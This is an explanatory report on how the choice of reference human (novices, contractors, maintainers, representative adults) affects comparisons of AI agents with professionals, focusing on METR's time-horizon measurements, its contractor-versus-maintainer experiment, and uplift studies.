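# Choosing the reference human in comparisons of AI agents with professionals

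## What a reference human is and which choices define one

Researchers often describe what an AI system can do by comparing it with people. The system is usually an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser. The researchers give the agent a piece of professional work, such as fixing a bug in a program or designing a machine-learning experiment, and compare its result, or the time it took, with those of people who did the same work. Claims that an agent "matches professionals" or "makes developers faster" come from these comparisons.

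The reference human is the person or group that an AI agent is compared with. The choice matters because people differ widely in how well and how fast they do the same job, yet many published claims leave it vague. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point to AI developers' reports that place a model "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. They propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers would report who the people were, how they recruited them, how the people's test differed from the AI's, and what they did to get people to perform at their best.

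In benchmark research, the reference human is usually a set of baseliners, people whom researchers pay to attempt benchmark tasks for comparison with the AI. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, uses the word in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) for professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average. A reference human can also be an employee doing ordinary work, or even a mathematical model of a person.

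### The choices

General skill is how good someone is at a kind of work, wherever they do it. At one end of the range, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It would rank an AI system by the share of that sample the system outperforms, so a system above the median on all ten of the paper's mental faculties matches at least half of the sample on each. At the other end, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design and interpret machine-learning experiments, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Very few adults have trained a language model, so a system could outdo 99% of a representative sample at that work and still lose to all 24 researchers. The reference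 human could also be a novice or the median worker in an occupation, and "human-level" can mean any of these.

Context is knowledge of a particular project, including its code, history and conventions, as distinct from general skill. In software, the person with the most context is usually a maintainer, a developer who looks after a code repository (a project's files and the record of their changes) and decides which changes go in. Researchers can deliberately exclude context. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had people and models build AI agents for business tasks, and they barred people from attempting tasks they had written themselves. Participants had to learn the requirements by questioning a simulated customer. The human participants uncovered 83% of the requirements, against 65% for the best model. Someone who had worked in that business for years would have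 known many of the requirements at the start.

People also have to learn the test itself. In *TasteVal* the experts sent written descriptions of experiments to an AI programmer, and an automatic monitor rejected descriptions that broke the rules. It rejected 5.6 per run from the best experts and 0.5 per run from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. Most of the rejected human descriptions lacked detail, and across all human runs the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. Rejections used up no computing time, so they probably had little effect on the experts' final scores, but the same mistakes would lower newcomers' scores on a test that penalized them.

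A time limit can make people fail at tasks they would complete with more time. Srivastava and colleagues gave people a soft limit of four hours per task, so someone who could have built a good system in six would have had to submit something worse. A time limit is one kind of budget, which is a limit on the time, computing or money that a person or an agent may spend on an attempt. Two sides can have equal budgets in one unit and very unequal budgets in another. Jaffe and Sherburn allowed experts and models the same 40 hours on an H100, a processor used for training AI models, and the same 120 hours by the clock. A run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, with salary at $119 an hour. Whether the match was fair depends on whether computing or money is scarcer.

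The human side of a comparison is harder to define now that people's tools include AI. The baseliners in *AppSci-Bench* could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent, so the comparison was between a model working by itself and a person working with that model. In Jaffe and Sherburn's comparison, everyone used the same AI programmer to run experiments, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This restriction isolates human judgement well but is less representative of how a researcher with free access to AI would work.

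Pay and incentives affect how hard people try and how well they prepare. A baseliner on a flat hourly rate has less reason to improve a passable answer than one who earns a bonus for a high score, or an employee who will be affected by the result. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before the task began. This made the human baseline stronger than it would have been with experts who had not prepared.

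The last choice is how to combine attempts, and it can reverse the result even after all the work is done. Srivastava and colleagues collected two human attempts per task and compared each with the mean of three successful builds by the agent. On a task that turns recorded customer calls into structured records, the two people scored 0.45 and 0.74 and the agent scored 0.64, so the agent beat the human average of 0.60 but lost to the better person. The same happened on questions about customer records, where the people scored 0.51 and 0.70 and the agent 0.65. Across all seven tasks, the agent beat the human average on three but the better attempt on only one (own count from the published scores). With two people per task, one more participant could change several of these results.

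Jaffe and Sherburn chose the human baseline that is hardest for a model to beat. They took the best human attempt on each of eight tasks, while a model's score averages over its runs. The 24 experts made 24 runs in all, so the baseline combines the work of eight different people, and no single researcher had to be good at everything. Opus 5.5 still came out ahead. Its compute multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means roughly that the expert baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing to reach the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn say this figure is relative to their tasks, computing budget, AI programmer and baseliners' skill.

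Another option is to count only successful attempts. In METR's study, 286 of the 558 human attempts at its longer tasks succeeded. Averaging working time over only the successes leaves out nearly half of the attempts (own calculation), and probably many of the people who would have needed the most time.

### Three questions that need different people

Which reference human is right depends on what the comparison is for.

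When the question is whether an agent can do a task alone, people serve mainly to show that the task is feasible and to measure its size. METR's time horizon, for example, is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Any competent person can supply the working time, but whether a task counts as a "two-hour task" depends on who does it.

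An employer deciding whether to hand work over to an agent needs to know whether it does the job as well as the person who would otherwise do it. The reference human should therefore be that person, such as the company's own lawyer or the project's own maintainer, and the agent's work should be held to that person's standard of quality. In software, a useful standard is whether a change is mergeable, meaning good enough for a maintainer to accept into the project without substantial further work. Code can pass every automatic test and still not be mergeable, for instance because it duplicates something the project already has.

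The remaining question is whether the agent makes that person faster. The change in a person's speed or output caused by access to AI is called uplift. To measure it, researchers compare people who have AI with people who lack it, rather than comparing people with the agent. The result depends on what the second group may use instead. The definition that McCaslin and colleagues cite measures uplift relative to existing tools, such as internet search. The usual method is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which people may use AI, or on which tasks they may use it. Without random assignment, developers might use AI mainly for jobs they expect to finish quickly, which would make uplift look larger than it is.

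An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. An agent may fail at a task alone and still save a skilled person hours by completing most of it. It may also succeed alone but slow an expert down, because checking its work takes longer than doing the task.

### An invented example: one repair, three people

Suppose a booking program shows the wrong date to customers in some time zones, and an AI agent takes 90 minutes to produce a correct, mergeable fix. Three people could have made the same fix without AI: a novice programmer, a skilled contractor who has never seen the project, and a maintainer with the same general skill as the contractor. All the numbers in this example are made up.

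| Reference human | Skill | Context | Time without AI | The agent's 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Low | None | 12 hours | 8 times as fast |
| Contractor | High | None | 4 hours | 2.7 times as fast |
| Maintainer | High | High | 30 minutes | 3 times as slow |

The agent beats the novice and the contractor but loses to the maintainer, although its repair is the same in every row. That repair also counts as completing a four-hour task if the baseliners are contractors, but a half-hour task if they are maintainers.

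The table also separates skill from context. The novice and the contractor both start with no knowledge of the project, so the threefold gap between them comes from skill. The contractor and the maintainer are equally skilled, so the eightfold gap between them comes entirely from context. The contractor spends the extra three and a half hours finding the code that handles time zones, working out why someone reversed an earlier fix, and learning the project's conventions for writing tests.

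Suppose the contractor and the maintainer each hand the repair to the agent, and we count only the time that needs their attention. Each spends 10 minutes describing the fault. The maintainer then spends 30 minutes checking the result, for a total of 40 minutes, a third more than the 30 minutes the repair takes without the agent. The contractor has to read much more of the code to judge the repair, so checking takes 80 minutes. The contractor's total is 90 minutes instead of four hours, a saving of more than 60%. An uplift study would therefore find a large gain from this agent if the participants were contractors, and a loss if they were maintainers.

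### Why driving has an agreed person and software does not

In driving, a licence sets a minimum for people, and regulators have specified a reference human for machines. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. Where it gives no specific rule, it requires these systems to perform at least at the level at which "a competent and careful human driver could minimize the risks". An annex offers two mathematical models of that driver as guidance. In the simpler one, the driver can only brake. This driver notices another car once that car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, and reaches full deceleration of 0.774 g after another 0.6 seconds. At 100 km/h, the driver travels about 32 metres between noticing the other car and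 starting to brake (own calculation). *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in. The simpler model braked later than the real driver in 27 cases and crashed in three of them, while the other braked earlier in 28 and seemed overly careful. Every real driver in the sample had avoided a collision, so this study too compared the models only with drivers who succeeded. In June 2026 a UN forum nonetheless adopted a similar standard in the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the phrase "competent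 and careful", which would have manufacturers explain how they determine that level and would not presume any one approach better than another.

Regulators can argue over the details of one named driver, but software work has no agreed reference human, so each research team picks its own. METR has picked differently in two of its best-known lines of work. Its time horizons are based largely on contract professionals new to the task, like the contractor in the invented repair. Its randomised study followed experienced developers working on their own projects, like the maintainer.

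## METR's time horizons: contract professionals new to the task

METR's chart of time horizons by release date is based mostly on how long contractors took on the tasks. If METR had hired other people, the same agents would have had different horizons. The trend over time might also look different, depending on how the change of people affected the times for short and long tasks.

### How a task gets its length

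For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks from three collections. Of these, 97 come from HCAST. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take people between one minute and 30 hours. Another seven come from RE-Bench and are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The remaining 66, called SWAA, are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. A program scores the answers. The tasks are designed to need little context, so the instructions and files contain nearly everything a competent outsider needs.

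The baseliners for HCAST and RE-Bench were outside contractors. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They averaged about five years' experience, and the software engineers had more. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. METR threw out HCAST attempts that used forbidden AI tools. It asked people to work as fast as they could, and paid bonuses for completing a task and for beating other baseliners' times.

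In RE-Bench, by contrast, baseliners could use AI tools and had a fixed eight hours to get the highest score they could. METR therefore set the length of these tasks at eight hours. It set the pass mark for agents at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The length of an HCAST task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. METR chose the geometric mean because human times on a task are roughly log-normal (taking twice the typical time is about as common as taking half of it) and because it predicted the agents' success better. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the study's main authors, wrote in January 2026 that ordinary averages would make the measured times about 25%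 longer.

The mean includes only successful attempts. The paper reports 286 successes but gives two totals for the attempts behind them, 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench together and about 460 at HCAST alone, so the success rate was either 51% or 62% (own calculations). METR had no usable human time for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each from similar tasks and from how long testers had taken when checking that the task worked.

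Such estimates have become more common. METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of this larger set, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report about four human attempts per task. They also report that 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The share in the original study was about 12% (own calculation).

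The chart has no single reference human. METR employees did the steps of under 30 seconds, and their times exclude reading the general instructions. Contractors did most of the tasks that take minutes to hours, with reading the instructions counted in their times. METR watched 50 of the contractors' recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. For many of the longest tasks, the "human time" is an estimate of how long a person would need.

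### From task lengths to a horizon

The agent then attempts every task several times: eight in the original study, six in METR's current procedure. METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each agent. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is one half. When a task is as long as h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. METR weights each task in a group of n similar tasks by 1/√n so that such groups don't dominate the fit.

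In the original study, the task length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizon. If the ratio is one fifth, an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks (own calculation). These are averages over very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

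The formula does not include the agent's working time. When agents finish a task, they are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work for two hours.

### What different people would do to the result

If METR kept the tasks, the pass marks and the agents' attempts but replaced the baseliners, each agent would pass and fail the same tasks as before, but the human completion times, t, would change. The effect on the time horizon, h, can be calculated from the formula. The derivations and the example with five doublings are this report's own calculations.

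Take first a group that needs k times as long on every task, so that t′ = k·t. Then log t = log t′ − log k, and

β(log h − log t) = β(log(k·h) − log t′).

The new horizon is k·h. Using a group that works twice as fast (k = ½) halves every agent's horizon. The doubling time stays the same, because if h doubles every D months, k·h does too.

This is why METR trusts the trend more than any single horizon. The paper's example starts with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and assumes a doubling time of 218 days. On those figures, agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving every horizon would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

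Now take a group whose advantage depends on the length of the task, so that t′ = c·t^a. Then log t = (log t′ − log c)/a, and

β(log h − log t) = (β/a)(log(c·h^a) − log t′).

The new horizon is h′ = c·h^a. If h is h₀·2^(m/D) after m months, then h′ is c·h₀^a·2^(a·m/D), which doubles every D/a months instead of every D months, so the choice of people here changes the horizon's doubling time as well as its level.

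Hiring stronger people for harder tasks would have this effect. Let a = 0.8 and c = 1, with times in hours. A one-hour task still takes an hour, but a task that would take an ordinary contractor 32 hours takes 32^0.8 = 16, because the person hired for it is twice as fast. Suppose horizons measured by the ordinary contractor's times double every four months. They then go from one hour to 32 in 20 months, which is five doublings. Measured by the times of the people actually hired, they go from one hour to 16 over the same 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every five months. The agents' progress looks slower by the second measure, although they have improved by the same amount.

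METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark's task lengths are annotators' estimates of how long a fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR paid its contractors for seven attempts at six of these tasks. Four had the label "under 15 minutes", which METR counts as 3.9 minutes, and they took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, with a geometric mean of 32.9. Two had the label "1 to 4 hours", which METR counts as 120 minutes, and they took 131.6 minutes on average. The estimates were about eight times too short for contractors on the small tasks and nearly right on the large ones. One likely reason is that newcomers have to find their way around the code before making even a tiny change.

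Fitting t′ = c·t^a to those two pairs of numbers, with the annotators' guesses as t′, gives a ≈ 2.5 (own calculation). On METR's own tasks, the doubling time for models from 2024 was 143 days, so it should fall to about 58 days with the annotators' times. METR found about 70 days, which is fairly close given that the calculation uses only six tasks and the comparison spans two different benchmarks. The difference in human times could therefore explain most of the apparent speed-up, without any difference in the agents.

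Nguyen and Fithian's study helps to show why the agents' results alone cannot determine time horizons or how fast they double. They analysed 26 models with item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all the abilities and difficulties, or stretching them all by the same factor, leaves the fit unchanged. Those two choices correspond to c and a in the formula above. The agents' passes and failures determine the order of the models and their relative spacing, while the human times determine how many hours a given ability is worth and how many months a doubling takes. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted their abilities to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical.

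Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes. It mostly does, but the line is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI however long they take people. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. A curve that allows for the flat stretch predicted held-out results better and moved some older models' horizons outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. But they assume that the human times are a sound measure, so their curve describes how hard tasks are for AI relative to these baseliners. With another group, the flat stretch could have been in a different place or absent.

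### The people who gave up

Leaving out failed attempts lowers the estimates of how long tasks take. In an invented example, one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in four and a half, and a third stops after six hours without a solution. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is three hours. But the third person would have needed more than six hours, so the geometric mean for all three is more than about 3.8 hours. The effect is strongest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

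METR had two reasons for the rule. It could not afford enough attempts to work out, for every task, how the chance of success rises with the time spent. And many people failed because they lacked the expertise, got bored or were interrupted, which are reasons that have no counterpart in a model. METR accepts that the rule makes its lengths too short, especially for long tasks. In the formula, this means a is below 1. Horizons are then too low and the doubling time is too long, so agents have been improving faster than the chart shows.

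The standard statistical remedy is survival analysis, which treats a failed attempt of six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. It works only if people quit for reasons unrelated to how long they would have taken. METR's pay scheme makes that doubtful. Baseliners earned bonuses for successes and could move on to another task at any time, so someone who saw after 20 minutes that a task would be long had good reason to submit a guess and look for an easier one. That attempt would count only as evidence that the task takes more than 20 minutes, even though the person left because it would take much longer.

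The same incentive explains an odd result in METR's paper. METR fitted its curve to the baseliners themselves, as if they were another AI model. Since it paid them for up to eight hours on a task, it expected a human time horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about an hour and a half. OpenAI's o3 had already passed that in April 2025, with a time horizon of 110 minutes. METR reasonably regards the human figure as artificially low. The figure reflects how long these people kept going when quitting paid better, and is weak evidence of what they could have done in eight hours.

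This also weakens the case made in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which proposes a measure based on the baseliners' own success rate. The new horizon is the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than they were, and it doubles every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people's actual success rates is reasonable, but here the comparison is with people whom METR was indirectly paying to give up. The measure is also the point where the model's curve crosses the human one, and as the model's curve becomes as shallow as the human curve, that point moves towards infinity (own derivation), which may account for part of the rapid growth.

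### How far the numbers move

METR's analysis treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, instead carries the uncertainty in the lengths through to the horizons and doubling times. It accounts for failed human attempts, the small number of people per task and the tasks with only estimated times.

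Taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the adjustment for failed attempts equals one to two months of progress, and the difference between baseliners equals a little over four months (own calculations). So if METR had recruited contractors who were all unusually fast or slow, the chart would be off by a few months, but its slope would be much the same.

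ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. That possibility is the case with a = 0.8, and the only one on the list that could seriously change the doubling time. It is also quite plausible, since METR says that its baseliners' skills varied a lot and that it tried to match people with suitable tasks. If the best people got the hard tasks, the measured lengths of those tasks are too short, and a constant reference human would give a shorter doubling time than the published one. METR reran its original analysis using only the baseliners it trusted most, only the best time on each task, and only the worst, and found the results largely robust, but none of these checks holds the person constant from the short tasks to the long ones.

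Critics have also questioned the human times. Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, criticizes the use of the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's defenders cite the similar trends it found in other fields. Witkin replied that many of the horizons in that comparison are based on annotators' guesses, that the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. If the benchmarks share the same errors, their agreement is weak evidence.

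Kwa's January 2026 article, a general reply to the method's critics, concedes that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners, and that counting failed attempts would increase the estimated task lengths. It also concedes that different conventions about human times could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, but calls METR's choices reasonable judgement calls that matter less than applying them consistently. Kwa defends the long-run trend on the grounds that METR's tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length should not change the doubling time much.

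The arithmetic supports Kwa on the long-run trend. If the estimated lengths of the longest tasks were half what they should be, relative to the shortest, a would be about 0.925 and the doubling time would be only 8% too long (own calculation). But forecasts now rely on the recent trend, which covers a far narrower range of task lengths. If the same twofold error built up between one hour and 32 hours, a would be 0.8 and the doubling time would be 25% too long. Kwa passes on a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that if METR has misjudged the length of the longer tasks, most of which have no measured human time, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

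Alexander Barry, who has done statistical work for METR, recalls hearing that for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement, but he is unsure of the figure. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to guess too high or too low on long tasks would not.

### Where horizons stand at the end of 2026

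By early 2026 the tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

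On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which summarises the results from a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original study found a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, for 2019 to 2025.

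| Model | 50% time horizon | Added to METR's chart | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | March 2025 | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| o3 | 110 minutes | April 2025 | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | August 2025 | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) | December 2025 | Kwa |
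| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66 hours) | February 2026 | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | November 2026 | Faisal |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and METR changed its set of tasks twice over the period. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 12. ErnestScribbler's figure for the difference between people is a factor of 2.3 each way, which spans a factor of about 5 (own calculations). The two ranges differ in kind, but they suggest that for the strongest models of early 2026, the shortage of long tasks caused at least as much uncertainty as the choice of contractors.

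The November update adds longer tasks and relies more on estimates of how long they take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. An obvious reason to estimate is that timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Four attempts at an 80-hour task would use 320 hours of skilled work, about an eighth of the 2,529 hours of human attempts in the whole original study (own calculation). Estimates therefore probably set many of the lengths at the top of the scale, where the newest models' horizons now lie. Errors in those estimates affect the latest points most, and therefore also affect the 3.6-month doubling time.

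How much work fits in a "working week" also depends on who is doing it. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours, and says that its times probably overestimate what professionals need for equivalent work in their daily jobs. In its one direct measurement of that difference, maintainers of METR's own code repository fixed issues 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors did. If that ratio held for longer work, a contractor's 40-hour week would take someone who already knew the project about two to eight hours (own calculation).

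## The same repository issues timed for contractors and for maintainers

METR reports the experiment behind that ratio in an appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The tasks on its chart need little context by design, so METR also tried five real issues from one of its internal repositories. An issue is a written request for a fix or a change. METR's staff had to resolve these anyway, and the models could not have seen the solutions in training.

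METR's labels for the issues include the name eval-analysis-public. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), uses the same name for the repository containing the code for its figures. The maintainers therefore probably worked on the time-horizon study, and the contractors had to figure out its statistical software.

### Five issues and four contractor times

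METR compared its contract baseliners with the repository's maintainers, and also ran agents built on three 2024 models (GPT-4o, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). People graded every solution by hand, as they would a pull request (a proposed change submitted for review). METR split one issue into two tasks, making six in total, and has contractor times for four of them.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio | Extra time |
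|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | About 5.5 | 93 min |
| 9, part 1 | 235 min | – | – | – | – |
| 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 | 64 min |
| 10 | 20 min | – | – | – | – |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 | 88 min |

The last column is this report's own calculation. The contractor worked on a slightly different version of part 2 of issue 9.

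The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12 (own calculation), but each ratio is uncertain. The contractor on issue 8 scored only 0.25, so a proper solution would probably have taken longer, making the ratio of 5.5 too low. Counting only full-score attempts would leave two ratios, 14 and 16. The maintainers' times also look rounded, which matters for such short jobs. If the five minutes on issue 1 were actually eight, the ratio would be 10 instead of 16.

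Chance differences between people are unlikely to explain the whole gap. ErnestScribbler put the typical difference between two baseliners at a factor of 2.3. Even if all four contractors were slow by that much, maintainers would still be about five times as fast (own calculation).

Other repositories could give quite different ratios. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), a study of public repositories, finds that about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests take to resolve lies between repositories. Repositories also differ more for agents than for people, with a variance ratio of 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). These times include waiting for reviewers, so they are a poor measure of the work involved, but the variation is still a reason not to apply one repository's results to all the others.

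### What the contractors spent the extra time on

Like the contractor in the hypothetical repair, any newcomer to a repository has to find the relevant code, learn the project's conventions and history, and usually get the program running.

Getting to know the code can take up much of a small job, as it did in Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer who knows what each file does can write them in under five minutes, but a contractor has to read the files first. The contractor took 93 minutes and still lost a quarter of the marks.

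Some of the knowledge the contractors lacked wasn't specific to the project. They asked "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking versions of data) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a common statistical method for estimating uncertainty). Someone who had used both at another company would have known the answers, so these are gaps in skill rather than context.

Witkin, in Transformer, attributes the whole difference between maintainers and contractors to relevant expertise. Witkin also cites METR's review of 50 recordings of baseliners working on its ordinary tasks. Although those tasks need little context, the baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to do port forwarding.

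Skill alone can make a large difference to how long a task takes. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), METR's David Rein guesses that writing a 20- or 30-line script to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes and a junior one 15 to 30 minutes. The gap is severalfold even though neither has to learn an existing project. But METR's contractors were not juniors, so skill alone seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

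Samuel Albanie, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a comment on the paper that the gap comes mostly from onboarding, when a new member of staff learns the project. Maintainers did that learning long ago and have drawn on it for every issue since, while contractors have to do it during the task. Albanie uses tenfold as a rule of thumb for the benefit of onboarding, and concedes in a footnote that METR's staff have probably also been selected for being good at this kind of work.

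The times in the table allow a rough test of Albanie's argument. If contractors were just slower workers, their extra time would grow in proportion to the maintainers' times. If they mainly had to learn the project, the extra time would be similar for every issue. It ranges only from 64 to 93 minutes, although one issue took the maintainer four times as long as the others. This supports the argument only weakly, because the contractor scored 0.25 on that longer issue.

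Contractors took 8 minutes on average to grade a solution, only 2.3 times as long as the 3.5 minutes maintainers took (own calculation). This smaller gap also fits this explanation, because grading someone else's change requires less setup and less knowledge of tools than making one. However, contractors graded less consistently. Their scores had correlations of 50–60%, against 88–91% for maintainers, so they may have stopped before they fully understood the change.

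Whether newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time or a multiple of the maintainer's time makes little difference for a five-minute issue but a large one for long issues. Part 1 of issue 9 took a maintainer 235 minutes. A contractor would need about five and a quarter hours if newcomers add 80 minutes, the average in the table, but more than 48 hours if they take 12.4 times as long. Likewise, work that takes a contractor a 40-hour week would take a maintainer two to eight hours at METR's ratios, but nearly 39 hours if the difference is a fixed 80 minutes (own calculations).

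The truth is probably in between. A bigger job touches more of the project, so a newcomer has to learn more of it. METR mentions that junior engineers often need weeks of onboarding before they contribute much, so 80 minutes is at best enough to learn what one small issue requires. A contractor's time on part 1 of issue 9 would have been more informative than any of the four contractor times METR has.

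### Why the agents' results fitted the contractors' times

METR compared the agents' success on these issues with their success on its other tasks of similar length. The agents did much worse than the maintainers' times predicted, but their results were "reasonably consistent" with the contractors' times.

Issue 11 is the clearest case, because the agents failed it in all 30 runs. On METR's main tasks, the three models had time horizons of about 9, 29 and 39 minutes. If METR divided the runs equally among them, its formula would predict about 23 successes on a five-minute task and about 7 on a 93-minute task (own calculation, with the 80% horizon at a fifth of the 50% horizon). Zero is below both predictions but much closer to the second, which uses the contractor's time. However, agents often pass or fail a given task every time, so 30 runs on one issue provide little more evidence than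 a few would. The agents consistently succeeded on another task, which required adding a missing folder-creation step to one stage of a data pipeline.

The agents knew the tools and techniques that some contractors had to look up, but they had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. A contractor's 93 minutes therefore includes time spent learning things an agent already knows. The contractors' times predicted the agents' results fairly well in this experiment, but they may not predict the results of a model with different strengths.

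The experiment also raises the question of whom METR should time. Rein says METR wants people who would naturally be doing the tasks in the real world. For issues in METR's own repository, those people are its maintainers. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* goes further and argues that the main study measures the wrong thing. It says that most software work needs a lot of context, so researchers should compare agents with people who have that context, on tasks where it matters. Choosing tasks that need little context makes the comparison fairer to the contractors but less like most software work.

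That argument is right about whether an agent could replace a maintainer, but the contractor's time was the better predictor of which tasks an agent will complete in a repository it has never seen.

### Agents that start fresh and agents that keep notes

An agent without memory has to learn the repository again for every issue, as a newcomer does for the first. Suppose a person needs 80 minutes to learn the repository and then 7 minutes per issue, roughly as the table suggests. The first issue takes 87 minutes, but the average falls to 15 minutes over ten issues and 11 over twenty. A person who did one issue a day and forgot everything overnight would take 87 minutes each time (own calculations).

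Albanie expects agents to avoid this. Models read far faster than people do, but METR's setup left out most of what staff learn from, such as chat threads, emails, plans, related issues and records of earlier work. Albanie calls this a "context overhang" and predicted that time horizons would rise sharply once agents got the material. OpenAI's o3 landed above METR's long-run trend soon afterwards, but METR measured o3's horizon on tasks that need little context, so the result is not evidence for or against Albanie's explanation.

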